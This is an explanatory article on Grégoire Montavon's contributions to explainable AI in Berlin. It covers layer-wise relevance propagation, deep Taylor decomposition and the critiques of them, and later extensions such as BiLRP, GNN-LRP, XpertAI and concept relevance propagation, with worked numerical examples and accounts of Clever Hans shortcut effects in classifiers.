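# Grégoire Montavon's influence on explainable AI in Berlin

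## What is layer-wise relevance propagation, and what did Montavon contribute to it?

Grégoire Montavon is a machine learning researcher in Berlin who works on explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods for showing what a trained model's outputs depend on. Montavon was one of six people who wrote the 2015 paper that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes the score that a neural network gives to an answer, say "cat", and passes it backward through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel of the image has a share of the score. Montavon was then first author of the paper on deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that derives LRP's rules from calculus, so the theory is more clearly Montavon's work than LRP itself.

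Montavon has spent almost all of this career in Berlin. Montavon received a master's degree from the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in 2009 and a doctorate in machine learning from Technische Universität (TU) Berlin in 2013, according to *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon* from the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), where Montavon leads a research group. Freie Universität Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon* lists a guest professorship from 2022 to 2025. BIFOLD announced Montavon's professorship at Charité, Berlin's university hospital, which began on 1 April 2025 with a new group named Explainable Machine Learning in Medicine.

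Nearly everything that follows involves two neighbouring groups. Klaus-Robert Müller holds the machine learning chair at TU Berlin and co-directs BIFOLD. Wojciech Samek heads the AI department at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), where Sebastian Lapuschkin also works. The groups share authors and affiliations, and "Berlin school" is an informal label for them.

Montavon co-authored the paper that introduced LRP but did not lead the work. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) lists Sebastian Bach (who later published as Lapuschkin), Alexander Binder, Montavon, Frederick Klauschen, Müller and Samek. BIFOLD's *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains* credits a team led by Müller and Samek, while Fraunhofer HHI describes LRP as the work of its own group with collaborators from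 TU Berlin and the University of Oslo. Neither account singles out Montavon. Later HHI methods such as concept relevance propagation and AttnLRP build on the same backward pass, but Montavon is not among their authors.

### How LRP divides up a score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an attribution method that scores each input feature by its contribution to one particular output. A simpler method is to score each pixel by the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) point out in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that this shows what would make an image more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car, which is what we want to know.

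LRP starts from the network's ordinary forward pass. Each neuron j multiplies every input x_i by a weight w_ij to get a contribution z_ij. It adds these contributions and a constant called the bias to get z_j. Then it applies a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

LRP runs the other way. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to its own score, and each neuron j passes its relevance R_j down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

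R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

When a neuron feeds several neurons above it, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from each. The procedure repeats layer by layer down to the pixels.

Under the conservation principle behind the rule, total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next, so the pixel scores add up to the network's output. In the tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current entering a node must also leave it. Real networks lose a little relevance because the bias absorbs the fraction b_j / z_j of each neuron's relevance, unless one redistributes that fraction over the inputs.

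For example, a neuron with no bias, inputs 2 and 1, and weights 2 and −1 receives contributions of 4 and −1, so its output is 3. If its relevance is also 3, the basic rule assigns 4/3 × 3 = 4 to the first input and −1/3 × 3 = −1 to the second. These sum to 3, so relevance is conserved. The negative value means that the second input reduced the output.

When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, z_j is close to zero and the shares become very large. The epsilon rule limits this by using a small constant to move the denominator away from zero. With epsilon set to 1 (far too large for real use, but easy to follow), the two inputs get 4/4 × 3 = 3 and −1/4 × 3 = −0.75. These sum to 2.25, and the constant absorbs the missing 0.75.

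The alpha-beta rule takes another route and handles positive and negative contributions separately, with a weight for each. Put all the weight on the positive side and the inputs get 3 and 0. Put a weight of 2 on the positive side and 1 on the negative side, a common setting, and they get 6 and −3. (The 2015 paper requires α + β = 1 and the later papers α − β = 1, so the sign of β flips between them.)

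The same neuron and output therefore have four different explanations, three of which conserve relevance perfectly. This is possible because Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, and they state that procedures with different results may satisfy them. Conservation alone is therefore not enough to decide which explanation to believe.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

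Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) set out to fill this gap in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They wrote that the choice among propagation rules had been "mainly heuristic". The LRP paper had offered a Taylor expansion as an alternative to LRP and remarked that applying it layer by layer would approximate LRP. Deep Taylor decomposition developed that remark into a working theory. The 2015 paper was published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2017 and won the journal's best paper award for 2020.

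A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a complicated function with a linear one near some chosen point. Choose a root point, meaning an input x̃ at which the function is zero, and the output splits into one term per input:

R_i = (slope in direction i, measured at x̃) × (x_i − x̃_i)

Each term is a candidate relevance score. For a network that detects buildings, a good root point would be the input photograph with the building blurred out. The two images differ only where the building is, so the relevance is assigned to that region.

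Applied to a whole network at once, this works badly. The search for the nearest root is slow and may have no reliable solution, and the higher-order terms that the expansion drops can carry much of the output. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. The neuron in the worked example computes 2x₁ − x₂, so its roots are simply the points where the second input is twice the first. Three ways of picking one lead to three propagation rules:

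| Choice of root | Root point | Relevance of the two inputs | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The origin | (0, 0) | 4 and −1 | Basic rule |
| Reduce only the inputs with positive weights | (0.5, 1) | 3 and 0 | Positive-only rule, or z⁺ |
| The nearest root | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 and 0.6 | Squared-weight rule, or w² |

The second input has a negative weight, so lowering it helps the neuron fire. Its value is 1, compared with 1.6 at the root, which is why its entry in the last row is positive 0.6.

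Montavon and colleagues choose the root based on the values the inputs can take. If inputs can take any real value, the nearest root is available, which gives the w² rule. Inputs that come out of a ReLU cannot be negative, and restricting the search to non-negative values gives the z⁺ rule, which matches an alpha-beta setting from the LRP paper. For pixels, which have a minimum and a maximum value, the team derives a third rule, z^B, that takes both limits into account.

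Extending the method from a single neuron to a deep network requires one more assumption, that a hidden neuron's relevance behaves like a neuron's output and can therefore be expanded in turn. The authors treat this relevance as the neuron's activation times a positive constant. The "constant" actually depends on everything in the layers above, but they argue that it varies little enough to ignore. With this approximation, the method runs on an existing network with no extra training.

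Montavon and his colleagues tested deep Taylor decomposition on images of paired handwritten digits, with a network that had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Taylor decomposition of the whole network lost a large fraction of the relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition with the training-free assumption kept all of it, and its heatmaps (images that colour each pixel by relevance) covered the digit fully. They also ran the method on two large image classifiers of the day, CaffeNet and GoogleNet. These experiments are good evidence that the method conserves relevance and keeps it positive, but much weaker evidence that its explanations match what the model computes (faithfulness). Montavon's team left the broader comparison with other methods to a separate paper.

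### From one rule to a mixture

The 2017 tutorial, published in *Digital Signal Processing* in 2018, gave practical advice based on the theory. It recommends using the deep Taylor rules by default, with z^B or w² in the first layer and z⁺ in all the others. If the heatmaps are too diffuse, or if evidence against the answer matters, it recommends switching the hidden layers to the alpha-beta rule with weights 2 and 1. The tutorial also shows how to implement LRP with four short operations per layer that reuse the forward and backward functions of any neural network library, which must have helped LRP spread.

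When the default rules work poorly, Montavon and colleagues recommend choosing rules by experiment, using a test called pixel-flipping. The test removes the most relevant feature, records the network's score, and repeats until no features are left. If the score drops fast, the heatmap found features the network was using. The researchers caution that the result depends partly on how one removes features, since a black patch is itself an unusual input.

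By 2019 the default had changed. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) recounts that Montavon, Binder, Lapuschkin, Samek and Müller, in an overview of LRP, argued for combining the basic rule, the epsilon rule and a new gamma rule. The gamma rule gives positive contributions an adjustable bonus. With no bonus it equals the basic rule, and with a very large one it becomes the positive-only rule. In the worked example, a gamma of 1 gives about 3.43 and −0.43.

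*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which Montavon co-wrote, applies such a mixture to VGG-16, a standard image classifier. It uses z^B in the first layer, the gamma rule in the convolution layers, with gamma shrinking from 1.0 to 0.01 across them, and the basic rule in the dense layers at the top. The reasons for such mixtures are more practical than mathematical. The 2019 overview advises users to inspect the layers of their network and "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him".

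### Do the heatmaps depend on the whole network?

The most damaging criticism came from Sixt, Granz and Landgraf at Freie Universität Berlin. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) examined a family of backward-pass methods that includes LRP and deep Taylor decomposition. It started from a sanity check that Julius Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018, which randomises a network's weights, beginning with the last layer, and tests whether the heatmap changes. The heatmap should change because the network's outputs do, but with the positive-only rule it barely changed.

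Their explanation is that under the z⁺ rule each layer amounts to a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends towards a matrix of rank one, which turns every input vector into a multiple of the same vector. Suppose, for example, that every layer has two units. The first unit sends 70 per cent of its relevance to the first unit below and 30 per cent to the second, while the second unit sends 40 and 60 per cent. If all the relevance starts on the first unit at the top, the split four layers down is 57.5 to 42.5. If it all starts on the second, the split is 56.7 to 43.3. The result barely depends on the starting point, which is where the network's answer enters the explanation.

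Measurements on real networks support this. On VGG-16, the positive-only heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical for the same picture. Sixt and colleagues also fed random relevance into the upper layers and measured how quickly the results from different random starts converged in direction as they passed down the network. The similarity rose to at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, for every method except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, a related technique that lets positive and negative relevance mix.

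Mixed rules partly solve the problem. With the basic rule in the dense layers, heatmaps on VGG-16 responded to the upper layers, but mostly through whole regions brightening or dimming, while the fine detail stayed the same. On ResNet-50, a deeper network, the tested mixture did not solve the problem. That mixture used alpha-beta rules in the convolution layers, so the result does not necessarily apply to the later gamma recipes.

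The Berlin school had already noticed the problem but had not identified its cause. The 2017 tutorial warns against networks with many dense layers because LRP spreads relevance too widely in those layers.

### Does the theory justify anything?

Sixt and Landgraf then criticized deep Taylor decomposition itself, mainly for the freedom it allows in choosing the root point. If the roots stay fixed under small changes to a layer's input, the method reduces to gradient times input, a much simpler method it was supposed to improve on. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the roots change with the input, the choice of root can influence the result arbitrarily, so the theory can justify any explanation.

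For the worked neuron, the roots form a line, and moving along it gives every pair of scores that sums to 3. The root (−1, −2), for example, gives 6 and −3. Allowing only roots that are legal inputs narrows the range but still leaves more than one possible pair. Montavon and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2015, when they noted that spreading relevance evenly over all pixels, or assigning it all to the first, would satisfy both conservation and positivity. They proposed using a well-motivated algorithm to choose the distribution. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the theory doesn't single out that algorithm, whereas four axioms uniquely determine Shapley values, a rival attribution method from game theory.

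They also checked whether the roots were valid for a Taylor expansion. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input. In a small three-layer network with random weights, only 38.7 per cent of the gamma rule's roots passed a necessary test for this, and the other rules also fell short of 100 per cent. This shows that the method does not ensure its own assumption holds, although a small, untrained network gives little indication of how large the error is in practice.

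Earlier work had found that positive-only heatmaps highlight the right object when a network answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. In their last experiment, Sixt and Landgraf trained such a network to 93.47 per cent accuracy and generated heatmaps for wrong answers as well. The heatmap stayed the same for the wrong answers. It did change with the question, because the question enters the network early enough to alter the features. A heatmap can therefore highlight exactly the right object without showing why the network chose one answer over another.

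### The reply, and a new derivation

Binder, Montavon and their co-authors responded to the randomisation tests. On ImageNet photographs, several LRP variants scored worse than plain gradients under randomisation, but clearly better when the researchers blurred the regions ranked as important and measured how far the network's score fell.

Binder and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the usual similarity score favours noise. A heatmap of pure static changes completely every time, so it gets a top score while explaining nothing, and gradients in deep networks are known to be very noisy. The second is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the grass affect the output, so a faithful heatmap should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34,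 which has connections that skip over layers, randomising one late layer left the output scores strongly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful explanation should barely change.

This is a good argument against ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change, and the authors claim no more than that. They accept that explanations should respond when parameters change, and would keep randomisation as a pass-or-fail test. But their reply does not refute the rank-one result, which is a theorem about matrices and does not depend on any similarity score. It also does not address the freedom in choosing the root point. The blurring test has its own weakness here, because on a photograph with one main object, a heatmap that marks the object regardless of the class in question will still do well.

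*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes instead that these heatmaps represent the input information that goes into a decision, not scores of the inputs. That would fit the experiment with the simple shapes rather well.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, November 2026) gives a new justification for LRP that does not use root points. It starts from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass from one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. Gibaru and Nyiri treat relevance as a flow through the network that must balance at every node, and compare it with the proportions in which each neuron's inputs contributed during the forward pass. LRP is the only balanced flow that matches these reference proportions exactly. Using only the positive contributions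 as the reference gives the z⁺ rule, and using the signed contributions gives the basic rule.

This gives conservation a firmer basis, and the objection about linear patches no longer applies because there is no expansion. However, the freedom that lay in choosing the root point now lies in choosing the reference, and Gibaru and Nyiri still compare the rules by experiment. In one test on VGG-16, a tiny disturbance shifted the basic rule's heatmap by 1.5 per cent and those of the other rules by about 0.1 per cent or less. So the rule that best resists the rank-one problem is also the most sensitive to small disturbances, which partly explains why practitioners ended up using mixtures of rules.

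### The horse and the source tag

The best-known result from LRP concerns the Clever Hans effect, in which a model gives right answers for a wrong reason. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and failed when he could not see them.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the term to image classifiers, with Montavon as fourth of six authors. In their most famous case, LRP heatmaps for a classifier that recognised horses highlighted a source tag, a small copyright notice that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. According to BIFOLD, the classifier could no longer recognise the horse when the tag was removed, and pasting the tag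 onto a picture of a car changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The edits make the case convincing, because a heatmap alone could have been misleading in any of the ways that Sixt and Landgraf describe. The researchers used the heatmap to decide where to look, then changed the image and confirmed that the answer depended on the tag.

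## What did Montavon develop with Eberle, Schnake, Kauffmann and Letzgus?

Much of Montavon's later work extends LRP to models and questions that its original rules could not handle. Oliver Eberle, Thomas Schnake, Jacob Kauffmann and Simon Letzgus each wrote a doctoral thesis on one part of this problem and published with Montavon. Eberle worked on similarity, Schnake on combinations of features, Kauffmann on models that learn without labels, and Letzgus on models that predict quantities. All four took roughly the same approach. They rewrote the model as a suitable network, or expanded its output into smaller terms, and then propagated relevance through the result.

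### Co-author or supervisor?

Public records document Montavon's co-authorship with these researchers far better than any supervision of them. The German National Library's entry for Eberle's *Explainable structured machine learning* (2022) lists Müller, Samek and Andreas Holzinger as contributors, without giving their roles, and does not list Montavon. TU Berlin's *Dr. Simon Leszek (ne Letzgus)* places Letzgus in Müller's group, and BIFOLD's *Thomas Schnake* describes Schnake as a doctoral student in TU Berlin's machine learning lab.

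Montavon also led a junior research group at BIFOLD. BIFOLD's *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* lists five doctoral researchers in the group, and none of these four is among them. This is weak evidence that he didn't supervise them, because the site only shows profiles of people BIFOLD has funded. He may well have advised some of the four, but the evidence supports calling him their co-author, not their supervisor.

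Montavon is last author on the papers that introduced BiLRP, GNN-LRP and XpertAI, and on the study of Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author is often the senior one.

### Turning clusters into a network

LRP works by running backward through a neural network, but many useful models aren't neural networks. K-means clustering, for example, places a centre in each group of data and assigns every point to the nearest centre. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, showed how to rewrite this procedure exactly as a small network, without retraining. They call this neuralization. Montavon was fourth of the six authors and one of the two corresponding authors.

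If two clusters have centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0), the point (1, 5) has squared distances of 26 and 34 to them, so it belongs to the first cluster by a margin of 8. The second feature adds 25 to both squared distances, so the whole margin comes from the first feature. Explaining only the squared distance to the point's own centre would attribute 25 of the 26 to the second feature, even though it doesn't affect which cluster the point belongs to.

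For a point x in cluster c, the network compares the cluster's centre μ_c with each rival centre μ_k:

h_k = 2(μ_c − μ_k) · x + |μ_k|² − |μ_c|²

This is the squared distance to the rival centre minus the squared distance to the point's own centre. The squared terms in x cancel, leaving a linear function like the one inside an ordinary neuron. A second layer takes the smallest h_k, because a point belongs to the cluster only if it is closer to that cluster's centre than to any rival centre. In the example, h = −8 × 1 + 0 × 5 + 16 = 8.

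To propagate this backward, LRP subtracts the midpoint between the two centres, here (2, 0), from the input and multiplies each difference by its feature's weight. The first feature gets (1 − 2) × (−8) = 8 and the second gets 5 × 0 = 0, as they should.

With several rivals, the comparison with the closest one gets most of the relevance and the others share the rest. A stiffness parameter controls the split, and Kauffmann and colleagues suggest setting it to one divided by the average margin. Suppose there is a third centre at (0, −1), with a margin of 11, and the stiffness is 1/8. The comparison with (4, 0) then gets about 59 per cent of the relevance, and the one with (0, −1) gets 41 per cent. The features get 4.74 and 3.26, which still sum to 8. The second feature now matters because it separates the point from the new rival.

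Kauffmann and colleagues prove that, when there are only two clusters, their rules give exactly the Shapley values measured from the midpoint. That partly answers Sixt and Landgraf's objection that the root point can be chosen freely. The midpoint is still a choice, but it is a natural reference for explaining why a point belongs to one cluster and not the other.

The approach also covers k-means on top of a deep network, and a version of kernel k-means, which allows curved boundaries. The number of neurons in the kernel version grows with the square of the number of points representing each cluster, so the team recommends about ten points per cluster. Methods such as DBSCAN and spectral clustering cannot be rewritten exactly in this way, so one has to fit a kernel k-means model to their clusters and explain that model instead, and the explanation is only as good as the fit.

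In one experiment, the team clustered messages from 20 newsgroups. The clusters matched the newsgroups poorly, with an adjusted Rand index of 32 per cent, where 100 means perfect agreement. But the explanations showed that two messages from different newsgroups were grouped together because of words like "version", "DOS" and "windows", which is a sensible reason. A low score against existing labels is therefore not enough to call a clustering bad, though a few hand-picked messages can't show that this one was good overall.

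*Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500 Financial Data* (2022) later applied neuralized k-means to clusters of financial market states. Kauffmann and Montavon have also worked on other distance-based models. BIFOLD's page *Dr. Jacob Kauffmann* lists their paper with Philip Naumann on explaining the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one dataset must move to match another. Their method attributes that distance to individual features so users can see what changed between the datasets. BIFOLD presented this work in March 2026.

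### Why do two images count as similar?

Eberle's main contribution with Montavon is BiLRP, a method for explaining similarity scores. Many models turn each image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare two items by multiplying their embeddings entry by entry and adding up the results. BiLRP scores pairs of features, one from each item, to show which part of one matched which part of the other. Ordinary LRP can only show which parts of each item mattered.

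Suppose the embedding has a single entry, the sum of an item's two features. Item A has features 1 and 2, so its embedding is 3. Item B has features 3 and 1, so its embedding is 4, and the similarity is 12. LRP divides A's embedding into 1 and 2, and B's into 3 and 1. Multiplying these shares gives a score for each pair:

| | B's first feature (3) | B's second feature (1) |
|---|---|---|
| A's first feature (1) | 3 | 1 |
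| A's second feature (2) | 6 | 2 |

The four scores sum to 12, so BiLRP conserves relevance too. For a real embedding with hundreds of entries, it computes a table of scores for each entry and adds up the tables. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, so researchers pool the scores over larger patches and draw lines between the patches that match. Eberle and colleagues also used BiLRP to compare numerical tables in historical astronomy books.

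### Clever Hans without labels

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP and an LRP method for anomaly detectors to look for Clever Hans effects in models that learn from data without labels for a particular task. Other developers often build on such models, so a single flaw can end up in many products. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, but the numbers below are from the 2024 preprint.

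The medical test simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans were available. The team combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a COVID-19 collection on GitHub. They trained a classifier on embeddings of these images from PubMedCLIP, a pretrained medical model. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 per cent. It classified every NIH image correctly but reached only 75.2 per cent on the GitHub images, where it wrongly classified 40 per cent of the COVID-negative scans as positive.

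BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-positive scans to text printed on the images. This text is a plausible cause of the false alarms, since negative scans in the same collection can have it too. The accuracy figures alone don't prove this, because the NIH and GitHub images differ in many other ways.

The team's test on photographs of trucks is more convincing because they changed the images. BiLRP showed that CLIP, a general model trained to match images with captions, relied on a logo in the corner when comparing two garbage trucks. When the team put a logo on every truck image, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the truck itself. On photographs of fish, however, all three models relied on the people in the picture instead of the fish.

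Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn by matching different crops of the same image, and a person in the middle of the frame is easy to match. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text and faces are useful clues for doing that. If this is right, collecting more data of the same kind won't fix the problem.

The industrial test used photographs of manufactured products, some with defects. A simple detector called D2Neighbors flags an image when its pixels differ greatly from those of every image of a good product. To explain its decisions, the researchers added a "virtual layer" that converts the image into frequencies and back. This leaves the detector's output unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to fine and coarse patterns as well as to pixels. LRP assigned most of the relevance to the real defects, but a noticeable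 part to fine-grained noise in the background.

The team then switched to a better way of shrinking the images, which smooths out such noise. The cleaner images lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, from 0.92 to 0.80 and raised the share of defects it missed from 4 to 26 per cent. PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector, also performed worse.

The researchers propose repairing the unsupervised model itself, so that everything built on it benefits. For CLIP, they found the features in an early layer that respond most to text and removed them. They took a similar approach with the anomaly detector. A model stripped of its text features will probably be worse at tasks where the text matters. An explanation can show that a model uses a logo, for example, but the person making the repair still has to decide whether that feature is spurious.

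### Walks through a graph

Schnake's work with Montavon goes beyond pairs to larger groups of features. It started with graph neural networks, which process graphs such as molecules, with atoms as nodes connected by bonds or distances. Each layer updates every node using information from its neighbours. A prediction can therefore depend on a chain of atoms, and a separate score for each atom would not show this.

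GNN-LRP, which Schnake, Eberle, Montavon and others introduced in 2020, tracks the route relevance takes back through the layers. Each route is a walk through the graph. If the output at node A is 6, and A passes half of its relevance to B, which passes a third of that to C, then the walk from C through B to A has a score of 1. Adding up the scores of all the walks that stay within a group of atoms gives a score for the group.

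The number of walks, and so the computation needed, grows exponentially with the network's depth. If every node has four connections, including one to itself, there are 64 walks into each output node in a three-layer network and 4,096 in a six-layer one. In 2023 Ping Xiong, Schnake, Michael Gastegger, Montavon, Müller and Shinichi Nakajima published a faster search in a paper BIFOLD lists as *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*.

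The search works because a walk's score is a product of the shares at each step. To find the strongest walk through a given neuron, the search needs only the strongest partial walk to each neuron in the layer before and can discard the rest, so it takes polynomial instead of exponential time. Route planners use the same method to avoid checking every possible route. The result is exact for walks through individual neurons but approximate for walks through nodes, since each node contains many neurons whose scores can cancel.

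### "Not good"

A list of walks is still hard to read, so Schnake's *Developing model-aligned and human-readable explanations for artificial intelligence* (2024) assigns relevance to logical formulas about the input. BIFOLD's *Researcher Spotlight* (2025) explains this method, Symbolic XAI, with a film review that contains the words "not good". Schnake calls the method the work of a team, which included Montavon.

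Suppose a model gives "good" alone a score of +2 and "not" alone a score of −1, but gives the two together −5. The separate effects add up to +1, so the combination must contribute another −6. A method that scores single words has to put this −6 somewhere. Shapley values split it equally, which gives −4 to "not" and −1 to "good", as if "good" were a mildly negative word. Symbolic XAI keeps the parts separate:

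| Formula | Relevance |
|---|---|
| "good" and no "not" | +2 |
| "not" and no "good" | −1 |
| "not" and "good" | −6 |
| "not" or "good" | −5 |

Each formula gets the sum of the terms for which it is true. This shows that the model treats "not good" differently from the two words taken separately, which is what we want to check in a model that judges reviews.

The method again requires a lot of computation, because a sentence of 20 words has more than a million possible subsets. A large score for the formula "not and good" shows that the two words interact, but users would have to test many sentences to establish that the model has learned negation as a general rule.

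Schnake also applied these methods to quantum chemistry, where the scores show how interactions between particular atoms contribute to a predicted energy. Chemists can compare the scores with known potential energies between atoms, which is a better check than judging whether an explanation looks reasonable. Xiong, Schnake, Montavon, Müller and Nakajima continued this work in a May 2026 paper, listed by BIFOLD, that proposes a "normalized relevance measure" as a unifying framework for explaining structures inside neural networks.

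### Why above this level?

Letzgus worked on regression, in which a model predicts a quantity such as a price or a temperature. A classifier's score usually has a natural zero, where the evidence for and against a class balances, but a predicted house price has no such point. The explanation for a predicted price of €500,000 therefore depends on whether someone wants to know why the house costs more than nothing, more than the average house or more than the one next door.

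Letzgus's thesis *XAI for understanding deep neural networks in regression* (2024) therefore lets the user choose a reference value. In terms of deep Taylor decomposition, the root point becomes an input for which the model predicts the reference rather than zero. Subtracting the reference from the output is not enough, because this only changes a constant and doesn't show which features account for the difference. Letzgus instead builds the reference into the model by either retraining or restructuring it. Letzgus also stresses that the scores should add up to the full output, because the output is measured in real units and an explanation that loses some of them is hard to use.

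Letzgus, Müller and Montavon extended this in *XpertAI*, a framework that splits a model's output into several parts, each covering one range of values. A question about the model can then be expressed as a combination of these parts. Suppose a model predicts that a wind turbine will run at 80 per cent of its maximum power. Wind speed accounts for the first 50 points. Of the remaining 30, wind speed contributes 20 and air density 10. To explain why the output is above zero, XpertAI attributes 70 points to wind speed and 10 to air density. To explain why it is above 50, XpertAI attributes 20 to wind speed and 10 to air density. Air density's share of the explanation rises from an eighth to a third, although the model and the prediction are the same.

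XpertAI works with other attribution methods as well as LRP. It won the best paper award at the 2025 World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence, according to BIFOLD's *Dr. Simon Letzgus*.

Letzgus and Müller wrote the main wind-turbine study, *An explainable AI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power...* (2024), without Montavon. They studied models that predict a turbine's output from the weather, and compared each model's attributions with those of a simple baseline built on known physics. The models included random forests as well as neural networks, so the study is more about attribution in general than about LRP.

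In their 2023 preprint, they report that a model's strategy reliably indicates how well it performs in conditions unlike those in its training data. This makes explanations useful in practice, because two models with similar test errors can differ in how closely they follow the physics. The same attributions can also help operators work out why a turbine is producing less than expected. But the method depends on a trustworthy baseline. Wind power has well-understood physics to compare against, and many other machine learning problems do not.

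## How was LRP extended to concepts and to language models?

From 2022, researchers in Berlin extended LRP in two directions. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) shows which internal features an image classifier used and where in the image it found them. New propagation rules also made LRP work on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Montavon co-wrote the papers on the 2022 transformer rules and on an alternative to CRP, but not those on CRP or AttnLRP, the later transformer method from HHI.

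### One heatmap per concept

An LRP heatmap can show that a classifier relied on a bird's head, but not whether the colour, the shape or the eye mattered. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues developed Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) at Fraunhofer HHI to separate these. They presented it in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), and the final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

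Each layer of an image network has many channels, and each channel responds to one kind of pattern anywhere in the image. LRP already computes the relevance of every channel on its way down to the pixels. CRP adds a mask m_j to the basic rule, which is 1 for the chosen channels and 0 for all others in that layer:

R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × m_j × R_j

Suppose a network gives "dog" a score of 4, and two channels carry all of it. The "fur" channel has a relevance of 3 and the "eye" channel has 1. They pass this on to two pixels:

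| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fur" channel | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "Eye" channel | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| LRP heatmap | 1 | 3 | 4 |

LRP shows only the last row, where pixel 1 looks unimportant. CRP shows the first two rows, where pixel 1 is the main evidence for fur and the eye channel counts against "dog" at that pixel.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the LRP heatmap mostly highlighted the head. CRP showed that the feature contributing most was a dotted texture on the bird's body. Users can also set masks in several layers at once to see how the network builds one concept from simpler ones. In a picture of a bee-eater, a channel for "animal on branch" drew on channels in lower layers for wood and colourful feathers.

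### What does a channel detect?

Channels are identified only by number, so someone has to work out what each one detects. The usual method, activation maximization, collects the images that activate the channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead propose Relevance Maximization, which collects the images in which the channel was most relevant to the prediction. The two sets of images can differ because a strong activation may have no effect on later layers.

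One of their examples is a Clever Hans effect in which VGG-16 relied partly on a watermark to recognise photographs of safes. Activation Maximization suggested that the channels involved detected white strokes. Relevance Maximization showed that the network mainly used them to detect writing, and that one of them also picked up watermarks on pictures of mops, screws and can openers. When the team switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another, the network could still recognise the safe, so the watermark helped but was not decisive.

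The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Removing it altogether could damage correct predictions, so the team suggests that correcting for it only in the affected classes may be better.

### Does CRP help people?

Achtibat and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 25 people for each explanation method. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to use a black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and had to decide whether the border had affected the prediction.

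| Method | Correctly detected an effect | Correctly ruled out an effect |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with Relevance Maximization | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in both columns. CRP's overall accuracy was significantly higher than that of LRP and the three other attribution methods in the study, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (which is based on Shapley values). However, participants rated CRP the least clear, while the people who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident and did worst. This is a good reason not to judge explanations by whether people say they like them.

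The participants knew which artefact to look for, which is rarely true in practice. The CRP group also saw example images while the others saw only heatmaps, so it is unclear from the study how much of the improvement came from the masks and how much from the examples.

### What does CRP owe to Montavon?

Achtibat and colleagues name deep Taylor decomposition as the mathematical foundation of LRP and credit the filtering idea to a tutorial by Montavon, Samek and Müller. Montavon and colleagues point out there that one can filter the propagated relevance to include only what flows through a certain neuron or feature map (also called a channel). This separates parts of an explanation that would otherwise blend together in the heatmap.

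The tutorial describes the idea in only a few sentences and includes no experiment on it. The HHI team turned it into a usable method, with masks across several layers, Relevance Maximization, software and a user study. Samek co-wrote both papers.

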